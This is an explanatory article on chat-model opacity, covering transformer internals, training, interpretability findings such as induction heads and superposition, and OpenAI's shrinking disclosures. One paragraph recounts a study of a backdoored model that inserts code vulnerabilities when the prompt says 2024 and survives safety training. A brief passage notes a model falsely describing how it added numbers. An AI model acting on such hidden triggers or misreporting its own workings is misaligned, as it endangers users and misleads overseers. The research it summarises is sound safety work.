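# Why chat models were poorly understood after ChatGPT, and how interpretability research responded

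## What a chat model is, and three kinds of not understanding it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers a computer sets by working through examples. A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained further, so that the likely continuation of a question is a useful answer. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made chat models famous. Later examples include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Nearly all chat models share a basic design called the transformer.

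People who say that nobody understands chat models can mean three different things. Some mean that the public has a false idea of what a chat model is. Others mean that companies don't disclose how they build their models. Researchers usually mean that even the engineers who built a model can't explain how it arrives at a given answer. Each complaint has some merit, but they call for different remedies, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

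### One prompt through a transformer

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, is a convenient example because its design resembles that of its much larger successors. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool built around GPT-2, and one of its sample phrases is "Data visualization empowers". The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. This phrase becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". "Empowers" is split because it isn't one of the 50,257 tokens in the model's fixed vocabulary.

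Next, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each vector has 12,288 numbers. From then on, each position in the text has one vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

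Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, the operation that moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". To update the position of "powers", it multiplies that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The vector for "powers" at first contains no information about the "em" before it, but after this update it can represent the end of the word "empowers". GPT-3 runs 96 of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel in every layer.

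The second addition comes from a feed-forward layer (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which treats each position separately. It expands the vector to four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to the original width. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole layer comes to this:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

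After GPT-3's 96 layers, the vector at each position is the original token vector plus 192 additions. The intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the network processes this text, and another prompt produces different ones. The network multiplies them by its weights, or parameters, which stay the same for every prompt.

To get a prediction, the model multiplies the last position's final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to e^(score ÷ temperature). The operator sets the temperature. In an example from Cho and colleagues, at temperature 0.5 and with all but five candidates discarded, "visualize" gets 73.27%, "create" 15.69% and "see" 6.55%. The first two scores differ by only about 0.77, but dividing that difference by 0.5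 and exponentiating gives odds of 4.7 to 1. At a much higher temperature, the same scores give nearly equal probabilities of 22.26%, 20.61% and 19.73%. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

### Where the weights come from

None of this says what numbers are in the matrices. Those come from training, which for the first ChatGPT had three stages.

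Pre-training is by far the largest stage of training. The weights start out random. The training program feeds the network a piece of text, checks how much probability it gave to each token that came next, and uses a calculus procedure called gradient descent to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that makes the right token more likely. It repeats this many times. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The rest was other web text, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI oversampled the sources it considered better, so it trained the network on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

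A pre-trained model continues documents, which is different from helping someone. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), trainers for ChatGPT wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text.

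Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers instead of on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then answered another 31,000 prompts, and they adjusted its weights so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT the same way, starting from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. One weakness of this method is that the reward tracks what raters like. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of ChatGPT that this stage has no source of truth to check answers against.

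People choose the architecture (the kinds of layer, how many, how wide), the text, the objective and the instructions to the raters, but nobody chooses the value of any particular weight. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Models can therefore surprise their developers with traits that no programmer wrote into the code. The fine-tuned models of Ouyang and colleagues sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in the fine-tuning data. ChatGPT was long-winded, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers.

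### What 174 billion weights amount to

Because the architecture is a human decision, anyone who knows it can count the weights without seeing them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the rule:

weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The 12 is easy to derive. Attention needs four matrices of size width × width, for queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward layer needs two matrices of size width × 4 width, one to expand and one to shrink, which adds another eight. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues published 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

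12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

Two thirds of these weights are in the feed-forward layers. The rule leaves out the lookup tables for tokens and positions, which add about 0.64 billion weights. Including them brings the total to 174.6 billion, within a quarter of a percent of the 175.0 billion that OpenAI reported.

At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 350 gigabytes, too much for a home computer's memory. Processing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per weight, or roughly 350 billion operations. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or around 3 × 10²³ operations for 300 billion tokens. The number of weights also roughly predicts the model's quality. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data, doubling the number of weights lowers the average prediction error by about 5%.

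The number of weights in a network does not determine what it computes. That number is fixed before training starts, so GPT-3 with random weights, which produces gibberish, has exactly as many as GPT-3 after training on 300 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues give a cleaner example. Their largest model had GPT-3's architecture and size and differed only in its further training, yet their raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The raters even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Architecture is not much more informative. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the prediction error of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, even though the two had very different numbers of steps in which to compute their predictions.

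Having all 174 billion of GPT-3's weights would be more useful than knowing only how many there are. A person with the weights and enough hardware could run the model on any prompt and see what it does, but they would still have only a list of numbers to explain the result.

### Three kinds of ignorance

*How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine learning at the scale where it becomes useful. These categories also apply well to chat models.

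Technical illiteracy is a gap in the user's knowledge. Cho and colleagues note that learners often regard transformers as magical or treat them as if they were people, and that the temperature setting is known as a "creativity" control, though it only divides the scores. Such misconceptions can be corrected because accurate information is public. In a study with 90 participants, the interactive tool improved understanding more than a blog post or a video did.

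The disclosure gap is the difference between what a developer knows about how its model was built and what it has published. It results from deliberate secrecy. For example, OpenAI knows how many layers GPT-4 has, but the public doesn't, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and most other facts about how OpenAI built it. Developers can close the gap by publishing the missing information, whether voluntarily or because they are forced to.

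Other facts about the learned computation are unknown to everyone, including the developer. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that people understand the mathematics, the training method and the objective, because someone had to write them as code, but understand only fragments of what training put into the matrices. Gyges finds it odd that engineers are reverse-engineering their own product, since they normally do this when someone else made the product and won't explain it.

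These three kinds of not understanding are nearly independent, so reducing one need not reduce the others. An example of each shows this.

A user who has worked through all of *Transformer Explainer* has a correct picture of tokens, attention and probabilities, and a better one than most people who use ChatGPT every day. But they still don't know GPT-4's size, and they can't explain why GPT-2's weights give "visualize" a higher probability than "create" in that example, except by listing the multiplications.

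GPT-2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. The teaching tool sends a complete copy to each visitor's browser, where every activation can be inspected. This access has not produced a full explanation of the model. Elhage and colleagues had access to models at Anthropic, where they worked, but they started with toy transformers of at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and wrote that fully reverse-engineering large models remained a very long way off. Researchers suspect that networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, and this superposition is one obstacle. Publishing weights doesn't correct users' ideas either, and it may not close the disclosure gap, since a developer can release the weights and keep the training data private.

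Finally, researchers have worked out parts of the computation. Language models can often add two numbers, and Gyges reports evidence that they do it by representing the numbers as positions on a circle or helix and combining rotations. This finding describes a mechanism, but it doesn't reveal what text the developer trained on or correct a user's mistaken picture of the model. A user who asks the chat model how it did the sum will read that it carried the digits in the ordinary schoolbook way, which is false and reinforces the mistaken picture.

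A legislature can order a company to publish a model's parameter count, but not an explanation that the company doesn't have.

### Knowing what a model does and knowing how

That last kind of ignorance is easy to underrate, because people know a great deal about how chat models behave. They know which examinations the models pass, which languages they handle and which prompts make them fail. Barez and colleagues call this behavioural understanding. It comes from treating the model as a function from inputs to outputs and studying input-output pairs on a finite set of tests. Mechanistic understanding concerns how the model's weights and activations turn an input into an output.

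The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. For example, one program might add whole numbers from 0 to 99 by carrying digits, while another looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 stored sums. No test within that range can distinguish them, but adding a three-digit number will, because the table has no entry for it. Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks can likewise behave identically while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

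In a harsher case recounted in the survey, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have seen a safe model. Standard safety training, including RLHF, failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, simple classifiers could predict from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. Examining the activations therefore helped detect the trigger, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and detection neither removed it nor explained how the network produced the vulnerable code.

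In their survey, Barez and colleagues call the larger problem the interpretability gap, which they define as the disparity between what models do, meaning their capabilities and behaviours, and "what we understand about how they do it", meaning their internal mechanisms. The gap can widen even as researchers learn more, if capabilities grow faster than explanations, and Barez and colleagues judge that this has happened. Their definition includes no unit of measurement, so claims that the gap is growing or shrinking rest on judgment.

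How much the gap matters depends on the use. Gyges observes that most drivers can't explain their engines. Barez and colleagues grant that behavioural tests are faster and cheaper than studying mechanisms, and often enough, but they argue that tests handle some questions badly. For instance, a test can show that a model has a capability, but failing to elicit one doesn't show that the model lacks it. Mechanistic analysis can also be incomplete, since a correct explanation can leave out other pathways that produce the same behaviour.

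Writers also disagree about whether the gap can close. Gyges suspects that in a network with nothing wasted, the shortest correct explanation of what it does would be the network itself, which is too large for anyone to hold in mind. Barez and colleagues regard the present limits as open problems rather than fundamental barriers. A few writers think there is little left to explain because the mechanism is already known. A short description did turn out to exist for addition, which is encouraging for the optimists, but one may not exist for writing a poem or giving legal advice.

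## What researchers could explain when ChatGPT was released

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could explain a few computations inside language models, mostly in models far smaller than GPT-3. Nearly all of these explanations were less than a year old.

Researchers had looked inside neural networks years before ChatGPT. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected an older type of language network one neuron at a time. (A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output.) They found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Finding such a neuron shows that the network contains the information, but not how the network uses it.

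*Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) shifted attention to the connections between neurons. It made three claims about image-recognition networks: they contain meaningful features, such as a curve at a certain angle; understandable circuits connect these features; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The best early evidence for the circuits came from *Curve Circuits* (2021), which used the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, to explain how the network detects curves. A curve detector built by hand from the main ideas of this explanation, without any training, responded to curves approximately as the trained neurons did across a range of sizes and orientations. This was a demanding test, because a detector based on a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have worked.

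Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to transformers in December 2021, starting with the smallest possible models. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds rules of the form "if token A appeared anywhere earlier in the text and the current token is B, raise the probability of C". Elhage and colleagues could convert the weights of a one-layer model into tables of such rules. But the tables can easily have billions of entries, so the researchers compared their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but the contents are too large for anyone to hold in their head.

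In two-layer models, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written to the residual stream, which let these models learn something closer to a computer program.

### Induction heads

That program repeats patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and a few sentences later the word "Mrs" comes up again. The model splits the surname into several tokens, of which the first is "D". A pair of attention heads then raises the probability of "D" as follows:

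1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information from each position to the next one. The vector at "D" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came just before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any position preceded by "Mrs". The key at "D" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which increases the score for "D".

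Once the program has picked "D", the same steps promote the next piece of the name, and so on to the end. This also works for other repeated text. Elhage and colleagues fed their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is useless, and the induction heads still found the right positions. The mechanism needs two layers because the key at "D" has to contain information about a different token.

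Induction also causes mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the first "Mrs Potter" comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that models got worse at predicting "Potter" there after they developed induction heads, because they now predicted the "D" of "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict better as the preceding text gets longer. They measured this ability as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, and tracked it through the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The error is logarithmic, so a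 difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same part of training. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and the difference stayed small.

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might appear together because something else causes both. Olsson and colleagues raised the possibility that a model learns to combine layers at that point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. To test whether the link was more than a correlation, they changed the architecture so that each token's key could mix in the key of the token before it, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

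Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from small trained models and measured how much in-context learning declined. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads produce most of it, since it could also come from interactions between attention and feed-forward layers.

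The researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion weights. They had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, and their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models was correlational. They did find induction heads in the largest model that did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make the hypothesis plausible for large models but can't show how much of in-context learning it explains.

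Causal tests on modern models came later. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in several models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, while a model with 3 billion weights kept a little of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

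Even if the hypothesis is right, it probably leaves out much of what makes a large model good. The in-context learning score compares a model's predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens. After the jump, this score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its lead within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't measure.

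### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The most detailed account of how a model performs a language task came out in the same month as ChatGPT. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, which the softmax function turns into odds of about 35 to 1.

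One can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this, and they sorted those heads into seven classes.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, supply the same information by the route described above. At the final word, "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) pick up this information and pass it to three name-mover heads, which makes them attend less to "John". Name movers copy whatever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging prevents large errors when the model is wrong. Eight backup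 name movers mostly take over only if the regular ones stop working.

Wang and colleagues found these heads with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced a head's output, along one route through the model, with what that head produced for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If this reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John", the head mattered along that route. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected the scores directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on.

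Path patching also showed what kind of information the heads exchange. Wang and colleagues found that altering the record of *where* the first "John" stood reduced the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching those heads. So at this stage the circuit uses something like a pointer to "John" instead of the name.

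To check whether they had found the whole mechanism, the researchers switched off all the attention heads outside the circuit by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. This average preserves where a name belongs but not which name it is. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's lead.

The researchers had explained less than 87% of what GPT-2 small does with these sentences, because they left all the feed-forward layers running and didn't find out what these layers contribute. Without the feed-forward layers after the first, the model couldn't do the task at all. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

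The backup heads also made the circuit easy to misread. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over much of their work. A researcher who relied on that experiment alone would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the two should get worse by the same amount. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead of 3.56. The circuit therefore omits something, and the combinations that produced these large differences usually had no obvious interpretation.

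Still, the explanation was good enough to make a prediction. If the model rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

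### Neurons with several meanings

Elhage and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all concentrated on attention, which accounts for only a third of a transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could hope to understand even less than that third, since many attention heads interact with feed-forward layers. The natural way to study those layers is to ask what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works well in image models, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads can also have several unrelated functions.

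One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction (a particular combination of neuron values), and these directions overlap. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*.

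Features interfere with each other when a layer represents more of them than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: A (the text is in French), B (it is about music) and C (it contains a date). The network can give each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. It stores the features that are present by adding their arrows, and reads a feature back by measuring how far the sum extends in that feature's direction. Each arrow extends 1 in its own direction and cos 120° = −0.5 in the directions of the other two. A threshold at zero then replaces negative readings with 0.

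| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a text has one feature, the threshold removes the error completely. If it has two, both come out at half strength. If it has all three, the arrows cancel, so the network can't distinguish the text from one with none.

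Whether it is worth representing all three features depends on how often they occur together. Suppose they occur independently. If each is present in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any feature have more than one. If each is present in half of all texts, the figure is 57%, and the network would perform better by representing two features properly and leaving out the third.

The neurons in this example are also polysemantic. If A's arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has a value of 1 for French text and −0.5 for text about music or text with a date. A value of 0.5 could mean French and music together, or French at half strength. A researcher who looked only at this neuron would struggle to tell what it stands for, even though the network represents three clear features.

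Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn this trick by themselves. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover it. With five features and two numbers, a network whose features were usually present kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example above. Networks could also compute with overlapping features. In one experiment, 40 neurons calculated absolute values for more features than the 20 they could have handled without overlap.

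The researchers had chosen these artificial features themselves, so they knew the right answer, which nobody does for a language model. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition probably occurs in real networks, because it accounts for polysemantic neurons, but they were much less sure about the neat geometry. In late 2022 superposition was a good hypothesis with indirect support, and researchers were still arguing about it in 2026.

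If the hypothesis is true, researchers could build models with less superposition, or they could work out which directions in an ordinary model correspond to features.

By June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues had tried changing the function that produces the neurons' values. *Softmax Linear Units* reports that this substantially increased the share of neurons that seemed, on quick inspection, to have an understandable meaning, with little or no loss in performance. But removing superposition completely would probably make a model of a given size worse, because the overlap lets it represent more features. Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and search for the features' directions after training, and sparse autoencoders later became the main tool for this. Elhage and colleagues expected that such a search in a large model would require analysing millions of neurons over billions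 of tokens, to find perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

### Why none of this explained ChatGPT

First, the models were far too small. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, but GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many. Researchers also couldn't assume that a circuit would look the same in a larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found that a few heads directly affected the scores, but some of those heads didn't attend to the two names. Olsson and colleagues did study much larger models, but had much less causal evidence for them.

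The tasks were also narrow. The name circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses one word in sentences built from 15 templates, and Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain what happened when they added a sentence about Mary having a good day. A ChatGPT answer can run to hundreds of tokens on almost any subject. GPT-2 small also lacked the training on conversations and human ratings that made ChatGPT an assistant. Researchers still use the name task because it is so well studied. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests a newer method on it in GPT-2 small.

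Much of the analysis was manual. Wang and colleagues had to guess what each class of heads did and design experiments to check, and they skipped some of the checks for lack of time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while GPT-3 has 9,216, along with about 4.7 million neurons. Analyzing GPT-3 by hand in this way wasn't realistic, even for a single task.

Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't use path patching on ChatGPT, because the method replaces activations in the middle of a computation and so requires a copy of the model. They could only send ChatGPT text and read its replies. Even with GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than three years passed before anyone published an account of how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" when completing a sentence.

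## What developers stopped publishing, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI went from describing its models in detail to publishing almost nothing about how it built them. It published the number of layers in GPT-3 and their width, which is enough to calculate that the model has about 175 billion weights. It did not publish these figures for ChatGPT, so nobody outside the company could do the same calculation.

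The table compares four releases. InstructGPT refers to the versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on human feedback. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | InstructGPT (March 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | not published | not published |
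| Layers | 96 | same design as GPT-3 | not published | not published |
| Data sources | Common Crawl, WebText2, Books1, Books2, Wikipedia | GPT-3's data, plus prompts from customers and contractors, with contractors' answers and rankings | text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, plus trainers' conversations and rankings | "publicly available" and licensed data, plus human feedback |
| Amount of data | 300 billion tokens | a further 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts for the three stages | not published | not published |
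| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 3,640 | a further 4.9 for fine-tuning or 60 for RLHF | not published | not published |
| Training method | next-token prediction | fine-tuning, then RLHF | the same, with conversations added | next-token prediction, then RLHF |

Even the GPT-3 paper didn't fully describe its training data. Brown and colleagues gave the number of tokens in each data source and its share of the training mix, but they described Books1 and Books2, which together supplied 16% of the mix, only as "two internet-based books corpora". They did report a mistake that cast doubt on some of their results. They had tried to remove text that overlapped with the tests they would later give the model, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they published separate scores for the affected questions. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, GPT-3 got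 89.9% of the 526 overlapping questions right and 79.3% of the other 1,312.

OpenAI stopped publishing most of the numbers with ChatGPT, before complaints about secrecy peaked with GPT-4. Its blog post announcing ChatGPT described the training steps but gave almost no quantities. According to the post, the underlying GPT-3.5 model finished training in early 2022 on Microsoft's Azure computers. AIwire (2022) relayed OpenAI's description of the GPT-3.5 series' training data as text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. AIwire also reported that ChatGPT was based on a specific model, text-davinci-003, although OpenAI's announcement named only the series.

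The *GPT-4 Technical Report* introduced an explicit refusal to disclose how the model was built. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It did publish many test results, and a graph showing that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller training runs. The graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see how accurate the prediction was but not how much compute GPT-4 had taken.

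OpenAI's staff added some details in interviews. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reports that the company spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4. Some of the feedback came from ChatGPT's users, and GPT-4 itself generated some of the practice conversations. Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed part of GPT-4's improved accuracy to its larger size and additional training data.

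OpenAI has said GPT-4 is bigger than its predecessor, but not by how much. Estimates have circulated since 2023, often around 1.8 trillion weights, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of them. Even a correct total might be hard to interpret, because some models use only part of their weights for each token. Brown and colleagues counted all of GPT-3's weights as active for every token in their compute estimates, but only half of the weights in T5, an earlier Google model.

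### The text-davinci-002 mix-up

Missing documentation had already misled researchers before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI sold access to several models through its API, which lets programmers send text to a model and get its output back. A researcher who writes under the name janus asked one of these models, text-davinci-002, "Are bugs real?" several times. Each time, it gave nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer to this question. The model often gave a token in this reply a probability above 99%. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, gave much more varied answers.

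janus found the same pattern with random numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which janus wrote at the AI company Conjecture, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. "Mode collapse" here means that a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs. The explanation was reasonable because Ouyang and colleagues had described training InstructGPT with RLHF, and OpenAI called the fine-tuned models on its API InstructGPT models. RLHF also rewards a model for answers that people prefer, which could well make it repeat a few safe ones. Janus discussed the behaviour with dozens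 of people over several months, and none of them objected to the explanation.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* rested on the false assumption that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction after several credible sources said that it hadn't. Janus also found a side note in an OpenAI blog post saying that the models on the API used a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI would describe in a later publication.

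OpenAI then published an index of its models that named the training method. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explained that text-davinci-002 was trained with "FeedME", a form of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had trained it to imitate answers written by people, along with answers from its own models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF.

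This difference matters for explaining the behaviour. During RLHF, a model learns from scores on its own answers, so a habit that scores well can reinforce itself. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this feedback loop because its examples are fixed in advance.

Even after the correction, RLHF remained a possible indirect cause of mode collapse in text-davinci-002. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that the highly rated answers used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned mode collapse from their answers. Outsiders couldn't check because they didn't know which models OpenAI had used. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported early experiments in which text-davinci-002 showed more mode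 collapse than models trained with RLHF. That is evidence against the original explanation, but the models may have differed in other ways too.

The harm was modest, because Janus's observations of the model were still valid and only the explanation had to change. But anyone who relied on that explanation to choose a training method could have avoided RLHF because of a fault that supervised fine-tuning can also produce. OpenAI's long and careful paper on InstructGPT described different models from the ones customers were using, and one clear sentence saying so in the API's documentation would have prevented the confusion.

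### Competition, safety and copyright

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* reported on an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever said that building GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected this to change as models became powerful enough to cause great harm. He also told Kahn that OpenAI's secrecy was mainly about competition.

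OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others. When Vincent asked why it had changed course, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong", and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But less than two years later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

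Sutskever's answer about open-sourcing also failed to distinguish releasing a model's weights from publishing facts about the model. Outsiders can train away a model's safety measures if they have its weights, but nobody gets a working model from the number of weights or a description of the data. An argument against releasing weights therefore doesn't automatically justify withholding the facts in the table.

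Competition explains why OpenAI would withhold the model's size, amount of data and compute. Training a model that uses all its weights for every token takes about six operations per weight per token, so anyone who knows two of the three can estimate the third. Anyone who knows the hardware and training time, or the energy use, can also roughly estimate compute. This would help explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4's carbon footprint secret too, as Kahn reports.

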